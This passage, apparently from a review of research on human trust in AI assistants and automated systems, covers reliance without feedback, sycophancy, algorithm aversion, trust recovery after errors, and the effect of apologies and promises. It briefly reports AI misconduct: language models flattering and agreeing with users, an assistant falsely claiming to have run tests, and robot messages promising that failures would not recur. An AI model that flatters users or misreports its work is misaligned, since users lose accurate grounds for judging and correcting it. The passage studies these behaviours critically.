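The design also removed one way of learning without feedback. Someone who knows a subject well can judge an adviser by how often they agree. Suppose a user gets 80% of two-option questions right, and the assistant's errors are independent of the user's. The user will agree with an assistant that is right 90% of the time on 74% of questions, and with one that is right 60% of the time on 56%, so agreement is a rough guide to accuracy. A user who is right only half the time will agree with both assistants on 50% of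 questions, and so can't use agreement to tell them apart. Jones and colleagues put every student in this position by choosing equal numbers of questions that the student had answered rightly and wrongly. Even without outside feedback, an expert using an assistant in their own field could judge it better than these students could.

### Trust and self-confidence during writing

Many everyday tasks have no correct answer to reveal. *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) tracked trust during one such task. The 302 participants, all native English speakers who had recently used language models, had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, with GPT-4.1 available in a chat panel beside the text. After each of the model's replies, and before sending another prompt, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them in the task and how confident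 they were that they could complete it on their own. They sent between four and five prompts on average.

Trust rose by about 0.11 points per turn, and writers' confidence in themselves fell by about the same amount. Over a session of average length, each changed by roughly half a point.

Park and colleagues counted a change in trust as real only if it was at least two points, because smaller changes could be noise in the ratings. By that measure, trust was stable for 76.5% of writers, rose for 15.6% and fell for 1%, or three people. Writers whose trust rose had started at 4.0 on average, compared with 6.0, near the top of the scale, for those whose trust was stable. The average rise therefore came largely from initially doubtful writers catching up with the rest.

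Self-confidence changed more. It fell for 27.5% of writers, and for another 10.9% it fell and then recovered. Writers whose confidence fell asked the model to edit their text more often than writers whose confidence was stable, and their essays contained more of the model's wording and ideas. They also felt less like the author. Writers whose confidence recovered were more likely to ask for feedback on their own drafts than those whose confidence fell and did not recover. Handing over the editing may lower writers' confidence, or writers who are already losing confidence may hand over more of it.

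Park and colleagues suggest that writers have no simple test of whether a revision is good, so they judge by fluency and coherence and count each fluent output as a success. That would explain why trust almost never fell. This does not show that the writers trusted the model too much. The question was about support with an essay, which GPT-4.1 may well have provided, and a doubtful user who found the replies helpful had good reason to raise their rating. The fall in self-confidence is also hard to attribute to the model alone, because no comparison group wrote without it and a timed essay can be discouraging by itself. Nearly a fifth of the writers said the repeated ratings distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices.

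Trust drifted upwards in this study, whereas reliance without feedback stayed flat in Jones and colleagues' second experiment. The results are compatible because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. In both studies, most people also started with such high levels of trust or reliance that there was little room for an increase.

### Fluency in place of accuracy

Readers have long treated polished prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject, which worked fairly well when polish took effort. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge text without that sign. They wrote false summaries of academic topics in the same style as true ones, including an account of silk production under an invented Chinese dynasty. On a scale from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual), 81 non-experts who saw the plain text rated the false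 summaries 6.28 on average and the true one 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed". The topics may have affected the ratings, since the false texts were about silk and matcha tea and the true one was about quantum computing. Still, the experiment gives no sign that readers could tell true text from false by reading alone.

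More capable models may not make wrong answers easier to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used five sets of test questions to measure whether justifications from seven language models helped raters judge if the models' answers were right. Larger and more thoroughly trained models answered far more questions correctly, but their justifications were no better at helping raters identify wrong answers, and were sometimes worse. Rewriting the justifications in another style made no difference, whereas adding relevant outside information did. Most of the raters were language models, though a smaller study with people supported the result.

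Users can also mistake an assistant's wording for evidence. Biswas and Lin call a phrase such as "according to the agency's official notice" a "verification signifier" when the answer neither links to the notice nor quotes it. A user who accepts the phrase as proof may feel they have received feedback when they have not.

### Agreement and the user's own confidence

Lu and Yin showed how strongly a model's agreement with people can affect their reliance on it when they have no other way to judge it. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their partners again. The researchers chose the first 20 cases because most people felt sure of their answers. In those cases, a model's predictions matched the majority's answer 40%, 70% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. The model was 70% accurate in every group, and nobody received feedback.

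All three groups then saw the same recommendations in ten further cases that people found hard. People whose model had agreed with them more often were more likely to follow it, including when it was wrong. They also judged it more accurate and more competent, although its only advantage was that it had agreed with them more often, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) separately varied how accurate advisers were and how often they agreed with participants. Without feedback, participants' reported trust followed agreement, not accuracy, although accurate advisers had somewhat more influence on their confidence. Agreement still mattered when participants received feedback. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people relied more on an AI system when its advice from different kinds of data agreed,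 even though this agreement carried no information about whether the system was right.

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022) tested the same idea and found that agreement with an algorithm had only a limited influence on how far people deferred to it. Agreement made people more confident in their predictions, but only when they received no feedback on outcomes.

Language models are often sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with users and flatter them. An assistant that always repeats the user's view is exactly as accurate as the user. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared a model's default behaviour with a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement. On test questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time and the default version 59.6%. But in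 experiments where about 400 people discussed policy questions or revised emails, participants rated the accuracy-first version less trustworthy than the default. Making the model more sycophantic than the default did not raise its ratings further. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) did find a benefit from added agreement. Participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and expressed more trust in the model's competence and integrity.

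In the experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the ordinary model was measurably sycophantic, but consulting it still improved people's average accuracy on questions with a right answer. It also made them more confident in their choices. Sycophancy may therefore harm users' ability to judge an assistant more than it harms the decisions they make with it, at least on questions the assistant usually gets right.

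Without feedback, people weigh a model's agreement or disagreement by how confident they are in their own answer, which gives them some protection against being misled. Across Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who were about 50% sure of their answer were almost as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth, while at 90% sure the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. But the questions were chosen to be difficult, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to mislead, though those who reported enjoying effortful thinking resisted somewhat better.

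Advice also changes people's confidence, which they would need to use to judge the advice. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people evaluated claims before and after receiving AI advice in several rhetorical styles. Their confidence rose after every style, including those that did not make their judgments more accurate. Users who feel surer after talking to an assistant may take that as a sign that the advice was good, even though any advice might have had the same effect.

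A small amount of outside information can displace these cues. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them, without saying which ones. From then on, participants' reliance on the model depended mostly on that figure and little on how often it had agreed with them earlier. Most users of a general-purpose assistant never receive such a score for the questions they ask, and even an accurate score would not identify which answers to check.

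## What a visible mistake does to trust and how far trust recovers

Users notice some mistakes almost at once, such as code that doesn't run or a restaurant that is closed when they arrive. The assistant may apologise or explain itself, but often it moves on to the next task and leaves the user to decide how much the mistake matters. In the best-known experiments on such decisions, many people stopped relying on a machine even though its errors were smaller than their own.

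### Choosing the worse forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people act as a business school's admissions officer. They used application data to predict how well former students had done, as a percentile of their class, and a statistical model did the same. In a practice round of 15 students, some people saw how far off their own predictions were, some saw the model's results, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

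People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was the better forecaster. Three further studies repeated this finding. In one, people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own predictions cannot be the whole explanation. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model outperform the human, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing the human's errors, which were larger on average, did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human. Dietvorst and colleagues call this pattern algorithm aversion and argue that people lose confidence faster in a machine than in a person who makes the same mistake.

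Some of the lost confidence was justified. In a study with 1,036 people, the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers. The model placed only six of the 50 states exactly right. People who had seen no results expected it to get 30, while those who had watched it expected 15. Seeing errors made people's expectations more accurate, but it also made them less likely to rely on the model, even though it was the better forecaster.

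The admissions study shows the same mismatch. People who had seen both sets of predictions estimated that the model came within five percentiles of the truth 37% of the time and that they themselves did so 32% of the time. Judging from the bonuses, the true rates were about 18% and 14%, so these people overestimated both but still thought the model was slightly better. Yet across the studies, most people who had seen the model's results bet on the human.

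The effect was not always large. In the airline study, some people thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Within this group, 63% of those who had not seen the model's results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. In a smaller version of the study, the effect was not significant among people who had seen the model win.

### Results that limit algorithm aversion

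*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments with the opposite result, in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The two findings are compatible if the difference is whether people have seen the algorithm err, which is how Logg and colleagues describe the earlier work. In Dietvorst and colleagues' admissions study, people who had seen no results were also more confident in the model than in themselves.

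Participants in those experiments also faced an unusually stark choice, to use the model for every prediction or for none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Someone who drafts an email with a chatbot can nearly always edit the result, so they have less reason to abandon the chatbot after one bad draft.

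Trust after an error may also depend on whether people believe the algorithm can learn. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) argue that an error can increase trust if people think the algorithm can learn from it.

The evidence is mixed on whether people penalize language models more than humans for mistakes. When Jones and colleagues compared advisers, a mediocre record reduced reliance on the language model far more than reliance on the human advisers, but people had relied on the model much more to begin with and still followed its advice more often.

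*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested reliance on an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 American participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then said how much they would pay to use it on further diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

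The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen should have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Errors reduced reliance, but by much less than the fall in the tool's success rate justified. Bids were low even after a single error, perhaps because participants had to write the instructions themselves and doubted their own skill. The experiment offered no human alternative, so it didn't test whether people would have forgiven a person more readily.

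### One failure in seven drives

None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether trust comes back. *The Rise, Fall, and Repair of Trust for Automated Driving Systems* (Mishler and Chen, 2020) measured trust after a practice demonstration and after each of seven drives in a simulated self-driving car. The car drove perfectly on six of the drives. On the fourth drive, it met a serious hazard and, depending on the group, avoided it, asked the driver to take over, or failed to detect it. *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?* (Mishler, 2019), a thesis on an experiment with the same design, gives detailed results for 122 students. The hazard was construction work in the car's lane.

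Trust rose over the first three drives, then fell after the fourth in both the failure group and the takeover group. It rose again afterwards but levelled off over the last two drives, ending at about its level before the first drive and below its peak after the third. Trust in the group whose car never erred also stopped rising, but it stayed higher from the fourth drive to the seventh, so three good drives after a failure were not enough to erase the difference.

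Drivers in the failure group also rated the later drives as more difficult than drivers in the error-free group did, although the drives were identical.

The two groups' trust did not differ significantly after the event, even though only 38% of drivers in the failure group avoided a crash, compared with 98% in the takeover group. Trust fell somewhat more after the failure, and the experiment was too small to show that the two drops were equal. Drivers may also have seen the unexplained request for help as a failure in itself.

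### Confidently wrong answers

Many AI systems express confidence in their answers, which can make their mistakes more damaging. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgment, and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

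Normally the system was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was higher when it was right. After ten such questions, one group saw five wrong answers in a row, each with a stated confidence of at least 70%. The system then returned to normal for the last 45 questions. Over the game, this group bet five cents on average, compared with seven in a group that never saw the five wrong answers. Five correct answers given with low confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

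A second experiment varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Earnings per question after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
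| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

Bets dropped after a single error, but that drop could have been chance. Three errors clearly lowered bets, and five lowered them further. Errors beyond five did not lower bets any more, though earnings kept falling. Bets barely recovered by the end of the game, even though people who had seen five errors had by then relearned to judge the system's answers about as well as people who had seen none.

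These bets only partly measure trust in the system, because people also bet on their judgment that an answer was wrong. A low bet shows that someone was unsure whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones. This doubt is relevant to checking, since a user who no longer believes an assistant's stated confidence has more reason to check its confident answers. The game took under seven minutes on average, so it is weak evidence of how someone would feel the next day.

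Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested whether confident errors on one type of question reduce trust on another. They mixed trivia and mathematics questions and made the system confidently wrong on only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants therefore distinguished between the two types, but more than half of the loss carried over to the type without the confident errors.

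### Early errors and expert users

The Beta model implies that an early failure lowers trust more than a late one. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Second Chance for a First Impression?* with 201 people over three sessions in one week. Twice in each session, participants searched a housing website for the one home out of 12 that met a fictional client's requirements. They could ask an automated assistant for suggestions, which were always right in some sessions and always wrong in others. Eight groups covered every possible sequence of good and bad sessions.

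Participants could easily check a suggestion by opening the listing. On average, those who asked for a suggestion submitted it 15% of the time in bad sessions and 62% of the time in good ones.

Trust recovered well when two good sessions followed a bad first one, rising after each good session. Groups with two good sessions had similar average trust regardless of the order. But among groups with only one good session, average trust was higher when that session came first than when it came last.

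Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter, but this comparison is weak evidence for that. They averaged trust over all three sessions, so a good first session can raise all three ratings, while a good last session can raise only one. The same gap would appear if people gave every session equal weight and carried some trust forward.

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) found a clearer effect of order, but only among people who could recognise the errors. The data came from 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology at university. Everyone reviewed the same 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each with a label from a simulated classifier, which got 19 right and 21 wrong. Half of the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first.

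Experienced participants who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust and barely raised it over the 19 correct labels that followed. One of them noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier misidentifications "were too scandalous". Novices trusted the classifier about equally in both orders and overestimated its accuracy. They probably couldn't recognize many of the errors, so seeing them first didn't leave a bad impression.

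The order effect was strong in the ratings participants gave after every five pictures. In a longer trust questionnaire at the end, the effect fell just short of significance and did not differ clearly between experts and novices. A run of 21 errors is also an extreme way to start with any product. Still, the experiment suggests that the people best able to catch an assistant's mistakes are also the most likely to dismiss it after a bad start, and so to miss later improvements.

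### Which failures cost the most trust

People often judge a mistake by how badly it affected them and whether they can see why it happened. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) collected 199 real voice assistant failures for *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*. They also surveyed 268 regular users, who read descriptions of 12 kinds of failure and rated their confidence in an assistant that had made each one. The table shows five of these kinds.

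| Failure | Confidence in the assistant's ability (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Picks the wrong meaning of an ambiguous request | 62.6 |
| Wakes up when nobody has called it | 57.9 |
| Understands the request but gives wrong information or does the wrong thing | 44.0 |
| Does not respond when called | 41.2 |
| Keeps listening after the user has finished | 38.5 |

Users tended to blame themselves when their requests were ambiguous, and an assistant that wakes up by accident doesn't stop them from doing anything. They disliked failures that wasted their time. When asked separately whether the assistant would avoid causing harm, they were least confident after it gave wrong information or took a wrong action. In one reported case, a user drove to a restaurant and found it shut because the assistant had given the wrong closing time. People in the survey only imagined these failures, and they might react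 more strongly to real ones.

This ranking is worrying for anyone concerned about missed errors. A failure to respond annoys users but doesn't mislead them, whereas a wrong closing time sounds exactly like a right one. If users judge an assistant's ability mainly by how much it irritates them, a smooth assistant that is sometimes wrong may keep more of their trust than a clumsy one that is usually right.

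Evidence is mixed on whether failures on easy tasks damage trust more than failures on hard ones. They may, since a machine that can't manage something simple seems unlikely to manage anything harder. Mishler cites earlier experiments in which people lost more trust in an automated aid when it failed at a task they found easy. Anthis and colleagues expected the same and had the diagram tool fail on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, but average bids did not differ significantly, at 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones.

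Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange errors if they can see the pattern. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, so the pattern was fairly easy to spot. Language models can miscount the letters in a word yet summarise a long report well, so it is harder to form a rule about what to check.

### Why studies disagree about full recovery

Lee and Moray's plant operators regained most of their lost trust on the next trial, Mishler's drivers regained part of theirs over three drives, and Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants regained almost none of their willingness to bet over 45 questions. The number of later successes cannot explain these differences by itself. The pumps worked properly after each fault and the car drove perfectly, but the question-answering system kept getting about three in ten answers wrong. Five confident errors in a row are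 also stronger evidence of a lasting fault than one missed hazard.

Whether trust fully recovers also depends on what it is compared with. Mishler's drivers regained the trust they had before the first drive, but did not return to their peak or reach the trust of drivers whose car never erred. A researcher who had measured trust only at the beginning and the end might have concluded that the failure did no harm. Mishler thinks something similar may explain why two earlier driving studies found no loss of trust from takeover requests. In both, the researchers did not measure trust again until after three requests, by which time it may have recovered.

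All of these systems carried on after an error without acknowledging it, and users may interpret that silence differently in a conversation. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites work in which users took a chatbot's silence after an error as abandonment. If that reaction is common, trust could recover more slowly after an unacknowledged error with a chatbot than with a pump or a car.

Perhaps the biggest difference between these studies is whether people could stop using the system. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments made one binding choice and received no feedback afterwards, so the experiments could not have detected a recovery in trust. Mishler's drivers had to keep using the car, so they saw it perform well again. The housing study falls in between, because participants could search by hand instead. In the group whose assistant was always wrong, the share who asked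 for its help fell from 54% on the first search to 29% on the last. If the assistant had then improved, most of that group would not have found out. Another 26 people across the study never asked for help, and the researchers left them out of the trust results because they had no experience with the assistant to rate.

Outside the laboratory, people often keep using an assistant after an error, but for fewer tasks. Baughan and colleagues interviewed 12 users of voice assistants, several of whom had stopped using the assistant for the task that went wrong but kept it for simple things such as playing music. One user, after the assistant picked the wrong name from their contacts, made the next few calls by hand, then tried it again on the way to the car with keys in one hand. Low-stakes tasks let the user see the assistant succeed while avoiding the risky ones, but the trust this restores may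 be based on how well it plays songs rather than how well it does the task that failed.

Trust can seem to recover more fully than it did when a survey includes only current users, because it misses those who left for good. Suppose 100 people trust an assistant at 80 out of 100 until it makes a bad error. Thirty stop using it and their trust stays at 40, while the other 70 gradually return to 80. The average among current users would be back to 80, but the average among all 100 people would be 68.

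## Whether apologies, promises and accounts of the error restore trust

Chatbots apologise readily when a user points out a mistake, and some add a reason or a promise to be more careful. These are forms of trust repair, which is anything an assistant says or does after a mistake to restore trust. Most experiments on trust repair use robots, many of them simulated, that speak scripted lines. Researchers have studied repair by language models much less, and the results for robots may not apply to language models.

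### Four messages and the reasoning behind them

Researchers usually compare four messages. In *Having the Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) tested a short version of each with a virtual warehouse robot that sometimes fetched the wrong box.

| Message | The robot's words | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." | Expresses regret and respect for the person |
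| Denial | "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." | Moves the blame elsewhere |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box." | Changes what the person expects in future |
| Explanation | "I see, that was the wrong serial number." | Gives a reason for the error |

These categories overlap. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, explanation, acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. Two experiments on "apologies" may therefore test quite different messages. Explanations also vary, and the one in the table identifies the error but not its cause.

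In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023), Esterwood and Robert argue that an apology works only if people believe the robot can feel regret, and a promise only if they believe it can form intentions. In their experiment with 400 people, perceptions of the robot's mind affected how well apologies and denials worked.

How well an apology works also depends on the kind of error. In an error of ability, the assistant fails at a task, such as reading a date. In an error of integrity, it breaks a standard the user expects it to keep, such as by claiming to have run tests it didn't run. An apology may limit the damage from an error of ability, because even a capable assistant can occasionally misread a date, but admitting to a false report confirms that the assistant's reports can't be relied on.

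Some robot experiments support this distinction. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I don't believe you*, had a robot break a promise to people in a competitive game. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an apology could help when the lapse seemed to reflect a lack of competence. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants on a simulated military mission followed a partner that led them into danger. When the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered. When it explained that it had knowingly chosen a faster but riskier route, only its ability rating recovered. An AI agent that admits to skipping tests to save time may face the same problem, because its explanation is clear but reveals priorities the user doesn't share.

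People tend to dislike denials, even after an apparent breach of integrity, when a denial might seem the better choice. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that a robot's denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation after both kinds of error.

### Small effects that may fade with repetition

In Esterwood and Robert's warehouse experiment, 100 people each checked ten boxes fetched by a robot. The robot fetched the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. Four groups each heard one of the four messages after every error, and a fifth group heard nothing. Participants rated their trust before and after each error.

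On average, the messages made no significant difference to how much trust fell after any of the three errors. The differences between groups were closest to significance after the first error (p = 0.06) and furthest from it after the third (p = 0.77). This would be consistent with repair becoming less effective with repetition, but the evidence is weak because each group had only 20 people. Promises worked better for people who liked the idea of working with robots, but only after the second error, whereas Esterwood and Robert had expected repair to work best after the first.

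In their later experiment, *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), which had 240 participants, none of the messages fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after repeated errors. Apologies, explanations and promises restored people's belief that the robot meant well, but not their belief in its ability or integrity. Denials did worst on every measure.

Three errors were enough to prevent trust from fully recovering in this task, but this doesn't show that three is a general limit. Webb and colleagues point out that the robot kept making errors, which may have left too little time for trust to recover between them. A message that doesn't fully restore trust can still be better than no message.

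Repair messages, such as apologies, seem to restore slightly more trust than silence. Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 robot studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared repair messages with no repair. They found a statistically significant but small effect, with apologies and explanations working best. Esterwood called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). However, an average can hide large differences between studies. Of seven robot experiments on apologies that Esterwood and Robert reviewed in 2022, three found that apologies repaired trust, three found no effect, and one found that they reduced it.

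Compensating for the damage may restore trust better than any verbal response. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective response to a robot's repeated violations of trust.

### Good performance compared with good explanations

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, estimated how a robot's messages affect people who already trust it and people who don't. They analysed data from 16 participants, who each made 60 simulated hospital deliveries. For each one, they either sent the robot on its own or steered it by hand. The robot succeeded on 75% of its solo deliveries, regardless of what it had said after earlier failures. The researchers modelled trust as either high or low at any moment and inferred which from the participant's choices.

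| Event | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure with a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure with a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure with an apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure with a denial | 88% | 0% |

Denials were best at keeping trust high, and long explanations at restoring it. But one successful delivery restored low trust about twice as often as long explanations did.

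The differences between messages are uncertain. A quarter of solo deliveries failed, so the experiment had at most about 240 failures, or 60 for each type of message. Every failure came with a message, so the experiment can't show whether any message was better than none. Each delivery used a robot with a new name, so participants never saw whether a particular robot kept its promise.

### Explaining a refusal and admitting a failure

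An explanation may help only after some time. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot didn't come when called. One group saw the message "I'm busy." The other group learned, truthfully, that the robot first had to help someone evacuate the building. In both groups, the robot became available again 30 seconds later.

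On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust fell from 8.1 to 4.3 with the plain refusal and from 8.0 to 4.7 with the explanation. By the end of the game, it had risen to 6.2 with the refusal and 7.9 with the explanation. The explanation only slightly reduced the initial drop, but trust recovered almost completely in the group that received it.

A longer trust questionnaire, given before and after the game, gives weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Scores fell by nearly the same amount, 6.4 points with the plain refusal and 5.8 with the explanation. "I'm busy" is also curt, so some of the difference during the game may be due to its rudeness.

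Even a vague admission of failure can help. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people assemble six puzzles with a physical robot. In three of the puzzles, it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. It then responded in one of three ways:

- It carried on as if nothing had happened.
- It apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to make any necessary fixes.
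- It named the error and apologised, and corrected any misplaced or missed piece.

After a robot misplaced or missed a piece, people trusted it more if it admitted the problem than if it carried on. Naming and correcting the error did not raise trust significantly more than vaguely admitting a problem. When the robot froze, neither response helped, perhaps because many people saw the pause as normal processing time.

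Average trust fell from 6.7 to 5.7 out of 7 after the first failure, then changed little over the next two. This counts against the idea that each new error makes trust harder to repair, although the researchers didn't test whether admitting errors becomes less effective with repetition.

An admission also shows the user that the system can detect at least some of its own errors. An apology made only after the user has found the mistake does not show this. Reporting an error the user had missed is valuable even if trust falls as a result, because the user then knows about the error.

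### Repair after errors by people and by machines

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Langer, König and colleagues (2022) compared trust repair for a human colleague and an automated hiring system, which was neither a robot nor a chatbot. Over 12 rounds, 121 people, nearly all psychology students, received shortlists of job applicants from either the colleague or the system. In rounds five to eight, the shortlists were mostly male, although the applicant pool was balanced. Before round nine, participants received a message that acknowledged the problem, apologised and announced a fix, after which the bias ended.

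After the biased shortlists, trust in the automated system fell less than trust in the colleague, and it also rose less after the message. People may be more outraged by a biased colleague because they don't think a machine discriminates deliberately. Trust in the system rose less partly because it had less trust to regain.

Participants treated the colleague and the automated system almost alike. They accepted 73% of the colleague's shortlists before the bias, 27% during it and 73% after the message, compared with 69%, 28% and 69% for the automated system. Everyone received the message, and the shortlists improved straight afterwards, so the recovery could be due to the apology, the improvement or both.

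Guo's (2026) master's thesis, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, also found that trust fell more after a human teammate's mistake than after a robot's. But after an apology, an explanation and a promise, trust in the robot returned to its starting level, while trust in the human did not. Trust in the robot had started lower, so there was less to regain.

### Apologies from chatbots

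Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, studied apologies from chatbots based on language models. The 162 participants read conversations in which a user called Alice noticed an error. The chatbot gave a booking time that seemed wrong, invented a research reference, or suggested nursing and teaching when she asked about careers in problem solving and teamwork. Participants compared a bare "I'm sorry", an apology with an explanation, and an empathic apology that focused on the harm.

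Participants preferred the explanation after the wrong booking time, but the empathic apology after the biased career advice. The explanation for the biased advice mentioned the chatbot's training data, which some read as an excuse. They had no clear preference after the invented reference. Participants were also less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after an invented reference or biased advice than after a wrong booking time.

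Participants who thought chatbots had less capacity to think, plan or understand feelings were more likely to choose the empathic apology. People can apparently prefer an empathic apology without believing the chatbot means it.

These results concern preferences, not changes in trust. Every reply came with a successful correction, and Alice was always satisfied, so the experiment can't show whether a well-worded apology would lead someone to accept a second wrong answer. The explanation for the invented reference also gave Alice good reason to stay cautious. According to the explanation, the chatbot generated answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, which would also apply to the replacement reference.

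### Why a broken promise can do more harm than silence

Evidence on promises is contradictory. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe two experiments with robots. In one, by Karli and colleagues, a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. In the other, by Nesset and colleagues, a robot made a promise and then failed again, and trust fell further than when the robot had said nothing about its failure.

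A promise can make the next error more disappointing but still leave trust higher than silence would. Suppose a user's trust starts at 0.80 and follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, so that each error lowers it by a tenth. The first error lowers it to 0.72. If the assistant says nothing and errs again, trust falls by another 0.072, to about 0.65. If a promise first brings trust back to 0.80, the second error lowers it by 0.08, to 0.72.

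Disappointment alone therefore can't explain why a promise would leave trust lower overall. For that to happen, the user must count the broken promise as a further offence. They have learned that the assistant still makes the error and that its assurances are worth little, so the failure now looks like one of integrity as well as ability.

This doesn't always happen. In *Three Strikes*, promises did about as well as apologies and explanations, even though the robot kept making errors.

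Chatbots often can't keep broad promises. The underlying language model doesn't normally change during a conversation, so users have little reason to believe a promise never to invent another reference. A promise to use British spelling for the rest of a document is more credible, because the correction stays in the conversation and the model can follow it.

### Whether restoring trust is desirable

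If an assistant is no more reliable after an apology, a message that raises trust can make that trust less well calibrated. Esterwood and Robert's warehouse robot was wrong 30% of the time, whatever message it gave. Someone who trusted it as much after the ninth box as after the second would have ignored most of the evidence. No message fully restored trust, and this may reflect good judgement by the participants.

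In Mangalindan and colleagues' delivery experiment, misplaced trust could lower participants' scores. Participants earned 30 points for steering the robot by hand. If they sent it alone, they gained 50 points when it succeeded and lost 100 when it failed. At a success rate of 75%, sending it alone earned an average of 12.5 points (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100). The robot would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering by hand. Participants persuaded by a message to send it alone therefore earned 17.5 fewer points per delivery on average, though they avoided the effort of steering. Some of the long explanations included a statement that the problem would not recur, although the success rate stayed the same. Mangalindan and colleagues warn against using denials to shift blame when the robot is at fault.

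Trust can also fall too low, as it did when Dietvorst and colleagues' participants abandoned the better forecaster. Suppose an assistant copies figures from invoices correctly 95% of the time. Copying an invoice by hand takes five minutes. Checking the assistant's copy takes three, and a wrong copy has to be redone by hand. After one embarrassing error, the user believes the assistant is right only half the time. Using it would then seem to take 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 minutes per invoice, so the user goes back to copying by hand. It would actually take 3 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.25 minutes. Over 100 invoices, the user loses nearly three hours and never sees the successes that would correct the mistaken belief. Even a bare apology would help if it persuaded the user to try the assistant again and keep checking its work.

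Trust repair can work without returning trust to its old level. Webb and colleagues suggest aiming for "good enough" trust, which lets people keep working with a robot while reducing the risk of overtrust.

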